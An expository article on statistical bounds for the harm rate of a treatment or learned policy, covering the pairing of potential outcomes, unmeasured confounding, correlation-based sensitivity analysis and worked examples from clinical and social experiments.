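# Bounding the harm rate of a treatment or learned policy under unmeasured confounding

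## What the harm rate is and why data leave it open

The harm rate of a treatment, also called the treatment harm rate or the fraction negatively affected, is the share of people whom the treatment leaves worse off than they would have been without it. It differs from the average effect, a much more familiar quantity in causal inference. A drug may raise a population's average survival and still kill some patients who would have lived without it.

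The question also arises outside medicine. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, imagines a website that shows some users its standard page and others a new one, and half of each group clicks. The new page may have changed nobody's behaviour, or it may have driven away everyone who would have clicked on the standard page and won over everyone who would not, and the click counts are consistent with either case or anything in between.

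### Four types of person

Statisticians define harm using two potential outcomes for each person. Y(1) is what would happen with the treatment, and Y(0) is what would happen without it. Each is 1 for a good result, such as survival or a new job, and 0 for a bad one. This notation assumes that the treatment comes in a single version and that one person's treatment does not change another's result. Flu shots violate the second assumption because a friend's shot lowers one's own risk (Ding, 2023, *A First Course in Causal Inference*).

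Two outcomes with two values each make four types of person, whose names vary by field. Peña (2023), in *Bounding the Probabilities of Benefit and Harm Through Sensitivity Parameters and Proxies*, uses names from epidemiology, and the economists Christy and Kowalski (2024), in *Counting Defiers*, use names from studies of who takes up an offer.

| Type | Y(0) | Y(1) | Name in Peña | Name in Christy and Kowalski |
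|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always well | 1 | 1 | immune | always taker |
| Helped | 0 | 1 | causal | complier |
| Harmed | 1 | 0 | preventive | defier |
| Never well | 0 | 0 | doomed | never taker |

The harm rate is the share of the harmed type, P(Y(0) = 1, Y(1) = 0). Its link to the average effect takes two lines. If everyone got the treatment, the people who did well would be the always well and the helped. If nobody got it, they would be the always well and the harmed. Subtracting one share from the other cancels the always well:

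average effect = P(Y(1) = 1) − P(Y(0) = 1) = share helped − share harmed.

A treatment with a good average effect can therefore harm any share of patients smaller than the share it helps. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) compares two groups of patients. A drug helps 80% of the first group and harms the other 20%, while in the second it helps 60% and does nothing for the rest. The average effect is 0.6 in both, but a doctor would surely want to know which group a patient came from. An average effect of zero doesn't rule out harm either. Hernán and Robins's textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) lists both potential outcomes for twenty imaginary relatives of Zeus who might receive a heart transplant. Ten would die with the transplant and ten without it, so the average effect is zero, but the transplant would kill six who would otherwise live and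 save six who would otherwise die.

A policy is a rule π that decides from a person's recorded characteristics X whether to treat, with π(X) = 1 for yes and 0 for no. Its harm rate counts only the people whom it treats and harms:

harm rate of π = E[ π(X) · P(Y(0) = 1, Y(1) = 0 | X) ],

where E is the average over the population. Suppose the two groups of patients just described are equally large. A policy that treats only the group with 20% harmed has a harm rate of 10%, and a policy that treats only the other group has a harm rate of zero, while both raise the good outcome by the same 30 percentage points overall. The definition measures harm against a status quo in which nobody gets the treatment. A patient whom the policy passes over, and whom the drug would have saved, does not count as harmed. Kallus defines a separate quantity, the misclassification rate, that does count such patients,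 and a general version that measures harm against any existing policy.

Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Path-specific harm decomposition*, sort the literature by how it defines harm. Some authors call a treatment harmful when its average effect is negative. Others ask whether the treatment caused a bad result that has already happened. The harm rate is a forward-looking measure of how often treatment will make a person worse off.

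### The pairing: a gap that randomisation does not close

In an ideal randomised trial, chance alone determines who gets the treatment, so treated and untreated people are alike on average in every respect, recorded or not. The trial yields the two averages, P(Y(1) = 1) and P(Y(0) = 1), up to sampling error. It does not yield the harm rate, because nobody appears in both arms.

As Wu and colleagues note, a trial supplies only three equations for the four unknown shares, one share for each type of person: the always well and the helped add up to the average outcome with treatment, the always well and the harmed add up to the average without it, and all four shares add up to one. A fourth equation would have to describe how Y(0) and Y(1) are jointly distributed across people. Wu and Wang (2026), in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, give an example of two subgroups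 that both have a survival rate of 0.4 without treatment and 0.6 with it. In one, treatment helps 20% and harms nobody. In the other, it helps 50% and harms 30%. Even a trial with a million patients in each subgroup would find about the same two survival rates in both.

Data from real trials leave the harm rate just as uncertain. Yan and colleagues cite a lung cancer trial, KEYNOTE-189, in which severe adverse events occurred in 67.2% of patients on pembrolizumab plus chemotherapy and 65.8% of the placebo group. If the good outcome is the absence of a severe event, these figures fit a treatment that caused such an event in 1.4% of patients and prevented none. They also fit one that caused an event in 34.2% and prevented one in 32.8%. Oncologists would reject the second account, but they would need medical knowledge to do so, because the two percentages can't rule it out.

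Observing the same person before and after treatment does not help, because the person at each time is a different unit with one outcome missing. In Ding's example, someone's headache persists before an aspirin and clears after it, but it might have cleared anyway. Recording more characteristics helps somewhat, because the analyst can learn the average outcomes with and without treatment in narrower groups of similar people, but how the two outcomes pair up within each person remains unknown. Kallus proves that trial data determine the harm rate only if, in practically every group with the same recorded characteristics, everyone has the same result with treatment or everyone has the same result without it.

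Researchers can recover the pairing of potential outcomes if they make further assumptions. *Identification and Estimation of Joint Potential Outcome Distributions from a Single Study* (2025) does this by imposing conditions on an additional variable measured at the outset, and *The Promises of Multiple Experiments* (2025) does it by combining several trials under conditions that connect them. The answer then depends on whether those conditions hold.

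Christy and Kowalski raise the other qualification, which concerns the particular people in a trial rather than the population they came from. They imagine a doctor who picks three of six smokers at random and offers them money to quit. Two of those three quit, and so does one of the three without an offer. The doctor could have picked the three in 20 ways. Of these 20 draws, 8 would have produced these results if the offer harms none of the six and helps two, 6 if it harms one and helps three, and 12 if it harms two and helps four. So the random draw does carry some evidence about how each person's outcomes with and without the offer are paired, and here it favours the case with the most harm. They say themselves that the evidence is weak. A ratio of 12 to 8 should change anyone's beliefs only a little, and the results would also occur in 9 of the 20 draws if the offer affects no one, with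 three smokers bound to quit and three bound to continue.

### Hidden confounding: a gap in the averages themselves

Much of the data that might inform a policy comes from ordinary practice, where doctors, officials or the people themselves choose the treatment. Ding works through a study of kidney stones. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and a small puncture in 83%, which makes the puncture look better. But surgeons had used open surgery on 77% of the patients with large stones and only 24% of those with small ones, and large stones are harder to treat. Open surgery had the higher success rate both for small stones (93% against 87%) and for large stones (73% against 69%). Stone size is a confounder because it affects both which treatment patients get and how they fare. If the hospital had not recorded it, the confounding would have been hidden and nobody could have corrected for it.

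Unconfoundedness is the assumption that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, treatment is unrelated to the potential outcomes. Assigning treatment by coin toss guarantees this. In observational data, whether it holds depends on factors missing from the records, and Ding calls the assumption fundamentally untestable. The propensity score, e(x), is the probability of treatment for people with recorded characteristics x. Under unconfoundedness, it can vary with x, as long as it stays strictly between 0 and 1 and hidden factors do not change a person's chances further.

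Even a trial can be confounded when people don't follow their assignment. *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?* (2025) describes a trial of vitamin A supplements in which nearly 20% of the infants in the treatment villages never received them. Those infants died at about twice the rate of the control group. Neither these infants nor the control group received supplements, so the lack of supplements cannot explain the difference. Whatever kept these infants from receiving them seems to have been associated with poor health.

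Under hidden confounding the data no longer give even the two averages. The chance of doing well if everyone got the treatment splits into two parts:

P(Y(1) = 1) = P(treated) · P(Y = 1 | treated) + P(untreated) · P(Y(1) = 1 | untreated).

The last factor describes how untreated people would have fared with the treatment, which nobody observed. P(Y(0) = 1) has the same gap, because nobody observed how treated people would have fared without it.

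An unrecorded influence on the outcome is a confounder only if it also affects who gets treated. *Retrospective Counterfactual Prediction by Conditioning on the Factual Outcome* (Bodik, 2026) describes a randomised trial of a blood pressure drug in which some patients have an inherited resilience that nobody measured. Their readings would be low on both the drug and the placebo, while patients with severe underlying disease would have high readings on both. The trait links Y(0) and Y(1) but doesn't affect who gets the drug, because assignment is random, so the comparison of averages is unconfounded. The trait makes people who do well without the drug more likely to do well with it, so harm is rarer than it would be if the two outcomes were unrelated. If doctors had noticed the resilient patients and prescribed accordingly, the trait would also have been a confounder. Unconfoundedness therefore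 doesn't limit how the two outcomes are related, and an assumption about that relationship doesn't correct confounded averages.

### Bounds in place of a single number

Statisticians call a quantity identified when unlimited data, together with the stated assumptions, would leave only one possible value for it. The average effect in a randomised trial is identified, but the harm rate in general is not. Partial identification means reporting the whole range of values that remain possible. The ends of that range are sharp bounds if they are the tightest limits the data and assumptions allow, so narrowing them requires new information or a further assumption. In the website example, if we know only that the click rate is one half on both pages, the sharp bounds on the harm rate are zero and one half.

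An analyst can also relax an untestable assumption by degrees. A sensitivity parameter is a number the analyst sets to specify how far the assumption may fail, and the analyst reports how the bounds change as that number varies. For the pairing of Y(0) and Y(1), one such parameter is ρ, their correlation among people with the same recorded characteristics. For hidden confounding, a common one is Λ, the most that hidden characteristics may multiply or divide a person's odds of treatment by.

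### A population with known answers

Peña invented a population with both gaps but known true averages, so it is a useful test case. Everyone in it has a disease, and some get a treatment. Ten percent belong to a minority group. Scientists agree that membership affects both treatment and survival, but the law forbids storing that information, to prevent discrimination.

| | Majority (90%) | Minority (10%) |
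|---|---|---|
| Probability of treatment | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Survival with treatment | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Survival without treatment | 0.1 | 0.3 |

An analyst who cannot see group membership observes that 24% of people are treated (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6), with survival of 0.45 among the treated and 0.11 among the untreated, an apparent benefit of 0.34. The true survival probabilities are 0.42 if everyone is treated and 0.12 if nobody is, a benefit of 0.30. The raw comparison overstates the benefit because minority patients are treated more often and also survive more often with or without treatment. Without treatment, the people who received it would have survived at a rate of 0.15, against 0.11 for the others.

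Now let the law change, so that the analyst can record the group and work out 0.42 and 0.12 exactly. The confounding is gone and the harm rate is still open. It can lie anywhere from 0 to 0.12, since treatment can harm only people who would survive without it. These are the two extremes:

| Type | Share if harm is lowest | Share if harm is highest |
|---|---|---|
| Always well | 0.12 | 0 |
| Helped | 0.30 | 0.42 |
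| Harmed | 0 | 0.12 |
| Never well | 0.58 | 0.46 |

Both columns match the true survival probabilities, overall and within each group, but in one the treatment is harmless and in the other it kills everyone who would have recovered without it.

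## Worst-case bounds when all confounders are measured

Good study design can remove confounding, but it cannot show how each person's outcome with treatment pairs with their outcome without it. Kallus and others therefore identify the average outcomes by randomising treatment or by recording whatever guided its choice. They assume nothing about the pairing and report every harm rate consistent with the data.

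There is a strong case for reporting worst-case bounds instead of assuming how patients' outcomes with and without treatment pair up. Such an assumption can largely determine the estimated harm rate, yet it may be impossible to refute even with unlimited data. Two analysts could report harm rates of 2% and 30% from the same trial, and neither could show that the other was wrong. Worst-case bounds hold however the outcomes pair up, so a lower bound above zero proves that the treatment harms somebody, and an upper bound below the level a regulator will tolerate proves that the harm rate is acceptable. If the interval is too wide to settle either question, it still accurately describes what can be learned from the trial, and measuring more about the patients may narrow it.

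### The limits from a two-by-two table

Take people who share the same recorded characteristics x. Write μ1 for their chance of a good outcome with the treatment and μ0 for their chance without it. Under unconfoundedness these equal the success rates among the treated and untreated people in the group, so the data supply both. Let h be the unknown share whom the treatment harms. The four types of person then fill a table:

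| | Y(1) = 1 | Y(1) = 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y(0) = 1 | μ0 − h | h | μ0 |
| Y(0) = 0 | μ1 − μ0 + h | 1 − μ1 − h | 1 − μ0 |
| Total | μ1 | 1 − μ1 | 1 |

The data fix the totals. Once someone picks a value for h, subtraction fills in the other three cells, and the only remaining requirement is that no cell is negative. The cell for the always well requires h ≤ μ0, and the cell for the never well requires h ≤ 1 − μ1. The cell for the helped requires h ≥ μ0 − μ1, and h itself cannot fall below zero. Together:

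max(μ0 − μ1, 0) ≤ h ≤ min(μ0, 1 − μ1).

A treatment cannot harm more people than would do well without it, or more than would do badly with it. If it lowers the success rate by ten points, it must harm at least 10% of people. These limits, called the Fréchet–Hoeffding limits, are sharp because every h between them produces a valid table with the same totals. In the lung cancer trial above, μ0 is 0.342 and μ1 is 0.328, so the limits are 1.4% and 34.2%.

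The gap between the limits equals the smallest of μ0, 1 − μ0, μ1 and 1 − μ1. It is largest, at one half, when μ0 and μ1 are both one half, as in the website example, and it shrinks as either one approaches 0 or 1. If 98% of patients recover without a drug, the interval is at most two percentage points wide, whatever the drug's effect.

### Why recorded characteristics narrow the interval

*Individual Treatment Effects in Randomized Trials with Binary Outcomes* (Gadbury et al., 2004) derives bounds from a trial's two-by-two table and finds that the gain from matching patients in pairs depends on how good the matching criteria are. *Assessing Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Clinical Trials with Blocked Binary Outcomes* (Albert et al., 2005) considers trials that sort patients into blocks. In a renal disease trial, the blocked data gave narrower bounds than the overall success rates did.

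*Assessing the heterogeneity of treatment effects via potential outcomes of individual patients* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2013) also approached varying treatment effects through individual potential outcomes. *Assessing the Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects by Identifying the Treatment Benefit Rate* (Yin, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) targeted the benefit and harm rates directly. According to Yan and colleagues, economists had been bounding these rates since at least 1997. Kallus (2022) added sharp bounds that use all the recorded characteristics and apply to any change of policy, together with a robust way to estimate them.

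A small example shows why the characteristics help. Suppose a trial contains two equally large groups of patients.

| | Group A | Group B | Whole trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good outcome without treatment (μ0) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Good outcome with treatment (μ1) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Lower limit on harm | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Upper limit on harm | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The whole-trial results put the harm rate between 0 and 0.4. Averaging the limits of the two groups narrows this to between 0.15 and 0.25. The lower limit rises because, in the whole-trial comparison, the large gain in group B offsets the loss in group A. The upper limit falls because the whole-trial calculation allows every patient the treatment fails to be someone who would have done well without it. That is impossible in group B, where the treatment fails for 40% of patients but only 10% would have done well untreated.

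An analyst should therefore calculate the bounds within each group first and then average them. Yan and colleagues prove that this never widens the interval, and Lee (2023), in *Partial Identification and Inference for Conditional Distributions of Treatment Effects*, notes that it tightens the bounds when the potential outcomes are related to the characteristics. The characteristics need not be confounders. In a randomised trial none of them is, but they still help if they predict outcomes.

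A characteristic can predict outcomes without narrowing the interval. In Peña's population, μ0 is smaller than 1 − μ1 in both the majority and the minority, so the upper limit is 0.12 whether or not the calculation uses group membership. The interval narrows only if the term that sets the limit differs between groups.

Even if patients are matched perfectly on their characteristics, a trial shows only how often a treated patient does better than a different, untreated one. Ruiz and Madrid Padilla (2022), in *High Confidence Inference on the Probability an Individual Benefits from Treatment*, point out that this is not the chance that the treatment helps a single patient, because a patient's outcomes with and without treatment are usually related. Treating the two chances as equal assumes that these outcomes are independent, which *Sensitivity analysis for the probability of benefit in randomized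 controlled trials* (2025) describes as almost always unrealistic.

### Bounds for a change of policy

For a policy π that replaces a status quo of treating nobody, the sharp bounds are the group limits averaged over the people whom the policy treats:

lower limit = E[ π(X) · max(μ0(X) − μ1(X), 0) ]

upper limit = E[ π(X) · min(μ0(X), 1 − μ1(X)) ].

Kallus proves a more general version for a switch from any policy to any other. Where the new policy withdraws treatment, μ0 and μ1 are swapped in the formulas, and people whom both policies handle the same way contribute nothing. For the data to determine the harm rate exactly, one of the two outcomes now has to be certain only in the groups that the policies handle differently.

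In the example above, treating everyone has a harm rate between 0.15 and 0.25. Treating only group B has a harm rate between 0 and 0.05, and it raises the overall success rate to 0.75, compared with 0.6 when everyone is treated. Any policy that treats only groups whose average improves has a lower limit of zero, so under these assumptions one can never prove from data that it harms anyone. Its upper limit is usually above zero, so a harm budget has to constrain the upper limit. Kallus reports the same pattern for the misclassification rate of the policy with the best average outcome.

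### Estimating the limits

An analyst has to estimate μ0(x) and μ1(x) for every combination of characteristics x, often with machine learning. The obvious method is to put these estimates into the formulas for the bounds and average the results, but errors in the estimates then carry over directly to the bounds. Estimates from flexible models improve slowly as the sample grows, so these errors can exceed the sampling error that an ordinary confidence interval allows for.

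Kallus starts by rewriting the upper limit:

min(μ0, 1 − μ1) = μ0 + min(0, 1 − μ0 − μ1).

The function min(0, z) slopes below zero and is flat above it, like a hinge, so Kallus calls averages built from such terms "average hinge effects". The lower limit is also an average hinge effect, because it equals the average of −min(0, μ1 − μ0).

For the upper limit, the analyst estimates which side of the hinge each person is on. If μ0 + μ1 is below 1, μ0 is the smaller term and the analyst counts it; otherwise the analyst counts 1 − μ1. The analyst then estimates the average of the chosen terms with a correction for mistakes in the outcome model. The corrected value of μ0 is

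μ0(X) + (1 − A) / (1 − e(X)) · (Y − μ0(X)),

where A is 1 for a treated person and 0 for an untreated one. For untreated people, the second part adds the gap between the actual result and the prediction, scaled up so that they also stand in for treated people with the same characteristics. If the propensity score is right, the correction cancels the model's errors on average. If the outcome model is right, there is nothing to correct and a wrong propensity score does no damage. To keep a model from grading its own work, the analyst splits the sample into parts and applies each model only to people whose data did not train it.

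Putting someone on the wrong side of the hinge widens the interval, which still contains the sharp one. If an analyst counts 1 − μ1 where μ0 is smaller, the upper limit comes out too high, and the same kind of mistake makes the lower limit too low. Kallus calls this property double validity, and it requires only that the propensity score or the outcome model be correct. In a trial the researchers set the propensity score themselves, so with a large sample the bounds hold even if the machine learning models fit poorly.

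Kallus's confidence intervals rely on large-sample approximations. Ruiz and Madrid Padilla derive margins of error that hold at any sample size when the researcher knows the probabilities of treatment. For a randomised experiment, these margins depend only on the number of people and the desired confidence level, so a researcher can work out in advance how large a study to run. However, the margins are conservative.

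In Kallus's simulations, a single setting controls how well people's seven characteristics predict the outcome. When they predict nothing, everyone's chance of the outcome is one half with or without treatment, and the sharp bounds on the harm rate are 0 and 0.5. As the characteristics become more predictive, both bounds approach 0.25. Kallus deliberately did not specify how each person's outcomes with and without treatment are paired, so every value between the bounds is equally compatible with the simulated data.

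The real application uses a French experiment in which unemployed people received standard benefits, counselling from a public provider or counselling from a private one. The good outcome is a job within six months. Public counselling did slightly better than private on average, so a ministry might move everyone to the public service, especially if it also saved money. From the re-employment rates alone, the lower limit on the share of people harmed by that switch is zero. When Kallus adds the participants' background characteristics, the lower limit and the lower end of its confidence interval both become positive. The same happens for a move from standard benefits to either kind of counselling. Some people would therefore be out of work under the new programme who would have had a job under the old one, whatever we assume about how each person's outcomes under the two programmes are paired.

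This proves that some people are harmed, but not that harm is common. Kallus found the characteristics "somewhat uninformative", so they did not narrow the bounds much. The method does not identify which people are harmed, but the lower bound comes entirely from groups whose average outcome gets worse, so those groups are the natural place to start looking. The result applies only to people like those who took part.

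### Outcomes on a scale

For numerical outcomes such as earnings, blood pressure and months of survival, harm means that Y(1) is lower than Y(0) when higher values are better. The worst-case bounds, now called Makarov bounds, come from a question Andrey Kolmogorov asked about the sum of two random variables when only their separate distributions are known. Zhang and Richardson (2025) recount in *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* that Makarov and Rüschendorf answered it independently in 1982 and that Fan and Park applied the result to treatment effects in 2010.

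The argument works with one threshold t at a time. The treatment harms anyone with Y(1) ≤ t and Y(0) > t, and such people make up at least P(Y(1) ≤ t) − P(Y(0) ≤ t) of the population. It does not harm anyone with Y(0) ≤ t and Y(1) ≥ t, and they make up at least P(Y(0) ≤ t) − P(Y(1) < t). Choosing the most informative threshold for each limit gives

lower limit = max over t of [ P(Y(1) ≤ t) − P(Y(0) ≤ t) ]

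upper limit = 1 − max over t of [ P(Y(0) ≤ t) − P(Y(1) < t) ].

As before, an analyst should calculate these bounds within groups and then average them. For a yes-or-no outcome, they reduce to the Fréchet–Hoeffding limits. The strict inequality in the upper limit matters for discrete outcomes, for which Zhang and Richardson show that a widely used form of the bounds is not sharp. In the website example, replacing P(Y(1) < t) with P(Y(1) ≤ t) would raise the upper limit from 50% to 100%.

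Melnychuk, Feuerriegel and van der Schaar (2024), in *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of the Treatment Effect*, show the same ambiguity for an outcome measured on a scale. They build two models for one record from a partly simulated dataset. A high Y(0) goes with a high Y(1) in one model and with a low Y(1) in the other. The average effect is about 2.34 in both, but the distribution of individual effects differs.

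When the outcome is measured on a scale, even the smallest decline also counts as harm. Kallus's general theorem and Ruiz and Madrid Padilla's method both let the analyst count only losses beyond a chosen size. The bound for each cut-off is sharp, but a single pairing of treated and untreated outcomes may not reach the bounds for all cut-offs at once.

Estimation is harder here because the analyst must find the best threshold as well as learn the distributions. Yan and colleagues simulated 5,000 people for whom the treatment had a clearly positive average effect but harmed 22%. In one setting, the true limits on the harm rate were 0.082 and 0.333. Inserting predictions directly into the formula produced intervals that covered both limits in only 7% of 300 runs, while a corrected method similar to Kallus's covered them in every run. The simple method also set the lower limit too high on average,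 which is dangerous because it overstates how much harm can be proven from the data.

### Direct and indirect harm

Yan and colleagues split harm by the route it takes. Suppose a cancer drug attacks the tumour and also causes toxicity. Write M(1) and M(0) for a patient's toxicity with and without the drug, and Y(1, M(0)) for the patient's health if they took the drug but their toxicity stayed at its undrugged level. Then:

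direct harm = P( Y(1, M(0)) < Y(0, M(0)) )

indirect harm = P( Y(1, M(1)) < Y(1, M(0)) ).

Direct harm is the share of patients whom the drug would make worse off even if it left their toxicity unchanged. Indirect harm is the share whom the change in toxicity makes worse off. The two need not add up to the total harm rate. In one of Yan and colleagues' examples, the drug harms half the population directly and the other half indirectly, but each person gains as much by one route as they lose by the other, so the total harm rate is zero.

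The limits are again Makarov's, applied to these new pairs of outcomes. They also require that, among people with the same treatment and characteristics, no hidden factor affects both toxicity and health. Randomising the drug does not guarantee this, because it does not randomise toxicity. A well-designed trial therefore removes confounding for total harm but can still leave it for the two parts.

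The difference matters in Yan and colleagues' main application, the Moving to Opportunity experiment, which randomly offered housing vouchers to low-income families in the United States. Earlier studies had found that moving improved adults' mental health on average. Yan and colleagues measured mental health with an index of psychological distress and used exposure to neighbourhood poverty as the intermediate step.

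| Kind of harm | Estimated limits | Range allowing for sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.319 to 0.459 | 0.274 to 0.542 |
| Indirect | 0.042 to 0.935 | 0 to 0.969 |
| Total | 0.337 to 0.482 | 0.310 to 0.517 |

They conclude that at least 27% of participants were worse off for reasons unrelated to neighbourhood poverty. The total figure, at least 31%, is more reliable because the experiment randomised the offer of a voucher. Families had a say in where they lived, and whatever shaped that choice may also have affected their mental health, which could bias the 27% figure. Both figures count any worsening on the index, however slight. The data provide almost no information about indirect harm.

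### The same formula with a confounder missing

If the records for Peña's population omit the confounder, group membership, an analyst would mistake the observed survival rates, 0.45 with treatment and 0.111 without, for the true averages. The analyst would then calculate a lower limit of 0 and an upper limit of min(0.111, 0.55) = 0.111 on the harm rate. The true averages give an upper limit of 0.12, so under the worst possible pairing the harm rate exceeds the analyst's limit.

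The error comes from μ0, because the untreated people the analyst observes have poorer prospects than the whole population. If doctors had instead been more likely to treat patients with poor prospects, the calculated limit would have been too high. The analyst cannot tell from the records whether the limit is too high or too low.

With a harm budget of 0.115, a decision-maker would approve the treatment for everyone based on a calculation meant to cover the worst case. Kallus's safeguards against badly learned models do not help, because the models here describe the records correctly. A larger sample would give the same 0.111 with a smaller margin of error.

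## Limiting how the two potential outcomes go together

Wu and colleagues prove that a group's harm rate reaches the worst-case upper limit only if nobody in the group would do well either way, or nobody would do badly either way. Such groups are unusual. In the website example, the new page would have to reverse every visitor's choice. Hospitals have some patients who would recover under any treatment and others whom nothing would save. The lower limit is just as extreme, since it requires a treatment that harms nobody or helps nobody. Wu and colleagues argue that people who know the field can narrow these limits because they can say roughly how strongly the two outcomes go together.

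### A formula with one unknown

They measure that strength with the correlation ρ within each group. For outcomes of 0 or 1,

ρ = [ P(Y(0) = 1, Y(1) = 1) − μ0μ1 ] / s, where s = √( μ0(1 − μ0)μ1(1 − μ1) ).

The share who do well either way is μ0 − h, which makes the numerator μ0(1 − μ1) − h. Solving for the harm rate gives

h = μ0(1 − μ1) − ρ · s.

Under unconfoundedness, the data identify every term on the right-hand side except ρ. The harm rate falls linearly as ρ rises. Because s is at most one quarter, raising ρ by 0.1 lowers the harm rate by at most 2.5 percentage points.

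Not every value of ρ is possible. The harm rate must stay within the Fréchet–Hoeffding limits, and putting those limits into the formula gives the feasible range:

lowest ρ = −min( μ0μ1, (1 − μ0)(1 − μ1) ) / s

highest ρ = min( μ0(1 − μ1), μ1(1 − μ0) ) / s.

The correlation ρ can equal 1 only if μ0 and μ1 are equal. A treatment that helps many people lowers the highest possible ρ, because each person it helps has a good outcome with treatment and a bad one without it.

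Suppose experts place ρ between ρL and ρU, and that this range includes at least one feasible value. The sharp bounds are then

lower limit = max( μ0(1 − μ1) − ρU · s, μ0 − μ1, 0 )

upper limit = min( μ0(1 − μ1) − ρL · s, μ0, 1 − μ1 ).

If ρ is zero, the two outcomes are independent and the harm rate is μ0(1 − μ1). If the experts will say only that ρ is not negative, that product is the upper limit on the harm rate. In the website example, this assumption lowers the limit from 50% to 25%. For a treatment with an average effect of 0.2, the limit can be as high as 40% without any assumption about ρ, but at most 16% if ρ is not negative.

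### Certain harm from a treatment that works on average

Wu and colleagues give an example in which a quarter of a group would do well without treatment and half would do well with it, so the formula becomes h = (1 − √3 · ρ) / 8.

| ρ | Harmed | Helped |
|---|---|---|
| −0.577 (lowest possible) | 25% | 50% |
| 0 | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| 0.3 | 6% | 31% |
| 0.577 (highest possible) | 0% | 25% |

The treatment raises the success rate by 25 points, yet it must harm somebody if ρ is below 0.577, which they call paradoxical. They also prove that, whenever the average effect is positive, this threshold is 1/√OR, where OR is the odds of a good outcome with treatment divided by the odds without it (here 3). The threshold is 0.995 for an odds ratio of 1.01 and 0.01 for an odds ratio of 10,000.

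The paradox is less puzzling because the threshold is always the highest feasible ρ, so saying that ρ is below it amounts to saying that the treatment harms someone. An expert who caps ρ at 0.5 because correlations are seldom higher is therefore asserting that every treatment with an odds ratio between 1 and 4 harms people. The positive lower limit then comes mostly from the cap, not the data. *Is the treatment beneficial?* (2026), a Bayesian study of outcomes on an ordered scale, defends a cap of 0.5 because a stronger correlation begins to overshadow the treatment effect and makes it hard to infer. This is a reason of convenience, not evidence about how patients' outcomes go together.

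Wu and colleagues suggest that drug regulators look at the lower limit before approving a drug, and they cite Xigris, a treatment for severe sepsis. In a trial of 1,690 patients, it cut deaths within 28 days from 31% to 25%, but a separate analysis found serious bleeding 1.5 percentage points more common with the drug. With survival of 0.69 without the drug and 0.75 with it, the formula gives a harm rate of 17% if ρ is 0, 7% if ρ is 0.5 and zero if ρ is 0.86, and the trial data are consistent with all three. The manufacturer withdrew the drug in 2011 because it had failed to show a survival benefit. That is a problem with the average effect, so the withdrawal doesn't show which value of ρ is right, and a better estimate of ρ would not have revealed the problem.

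### Stronger assumptions about the pairing

Earlier researchers often made assumptions strong enough to give a single value for the harm rate. The crudest is monotonicity, the assumption that the treatment never harms anyone. Under it, the harm rate is zero and the share helped equals the average effect. Data can refute monotonicity, as they did in the French job-counselling experiment, but they cannot confirm it.

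Conditional independence sets ρ to zero within every group of people with the same recorded characteristics. Shen, Jeong and colleagues (2013), in *Treatment Benefit and Treatment Harm Rate to Characterize Heterogeneity in Treatment Effect*, introduced the harm rate under that name and used this assumption to estimate it in an analysis of a trial of implantable defibrillators. The assumption rules out any unrecorded trait, such as general frailty, that affects a patient's prospects both with and without the treatment. Yin, Liu and Geng (2016), in *Assessing the Treatment Effect Heterogeneity with a Latent Variable*, object that the two outcomes belong to the same person and that the records are unlikely to explain everything the outcomes share. The assumption remains popular, and *Offline Policy Evaluation and Learning with Harm Constraints* (2026) relies on it. It is easier to defend as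 a worst case. If ρ is positive, independence overstates harm, so a limit based on it is conservative, as Wu, Jiang and Luo (2025) point out in *Safe Individualized Treatment Rules with Controllable Harm Rates*, where they build treatment policies on ρ.

Yin, Liu and Geng weaken the assumption by adding one unrecorded trait and assuming the outcomes are independent given both the records and the trait. They can then identify the harm rate, but only with a detailed model in which the trait has a bell-shaped distribution and interacts with at least one recorded characteristic. When the outcome is on a scale, the interaction makes results more spread out in some groups than in others, and the pattern of spread shows how strongly the trait acts in each arm, but not in which direction. A trait that improves results on the drug and worsens them off it would produce the same distribution of results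 in each arm as a trait that improves both. The model assumes the trait's basic effect is positive in both arms. They present this as a harmless convention, but it fixes the sign of the relationship between the two potential outcomes, which is what the model is meant to determine.

Other methods use extra measurements. Yin and colleagues describe one that tightens the bounds with a secondary outcome under three conditions: monotonicity, transitivity and causal necessity. Causal necessity usually means that the treatment can change the main outcome only in people whose secondary outcome it also changes. If the secondary outcome is tumour size, this rules out a drug that leaves the tumour unchanged but kills the patient through a side effect, which is a harm doctors worry about. Another method needs at least three characteristics that are unrelated to one another within each of the four types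 of person. With more than three, researchers can test this assumption against the data, but such characteristics are hard to find.

*Identification and Estimation of Joint Potential Outcome Distributions from a Single Study* relies on differences between strata, which could be clinics. Suppose that, among people who would do well untreated, the chance of doing well with treatment is a in every clinic, and that among everyone else it is b in every clinic. Then each clinic's results satisfy

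μ1 = a · μ0 + b · (1 − μ0).

If one clinic has success rates of 0.2 without treatment and 0.5 with it, and another has 0.6 and 0.7, the two equations give a = 0.9 and b = 0.4. The treatment then harms 10% of the patients who would have done well without it, which is 2% of all patients in the first clinic and 6% in the second. The assumption rules out differences between clinics in skill, or in how ill their patients are beyond what μ0 reflects. To allow for such differences, the analyst can add a chosen shift to a and b in each clinic and see how the harm rate changes, but the data do not determine the shifts.

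### What the simulations test

To get a harm rate for a population, Wu and colleagues use one ρ for everyone and average the formula across people. They replace negative values with zero because a common ρ can be infeasible in some groups. They correct for errors in the outcome model much as Kallus does. When ρ is positive, replacing negative values with zero creates a corner in the formula, and their confidence intervals are reliable only if few people have values near it.

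They tested the method on simulated populations in which two recorded characteristics affect treatment and outcomes, while an unrecorded trait affects both potential outcomes but not who gets treated. The trait was strong, moderate or weak, and they simulated 1,000 datasets for each setting and sample size. With 2,000 people, the 95% confidence intervals contained their target in 93.6% to 95.9% of runs. With 500 people, coverage fell as low as 90.6%.

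The target, however, is the harm rate that would follow if ρ had the value the analyst chose.

| Unrecorded trait | True harm rate | Harm rate if ρ = 0 | If ρ = 0.2 | If ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 7.75% | 16.0% | 11.5% | 6.9% |
| Moderate | 9.34% | 14.5% | 10.2% | 5.8% |
| Weak | 11.27% | 13.1% | 8.9% | 4.7% |

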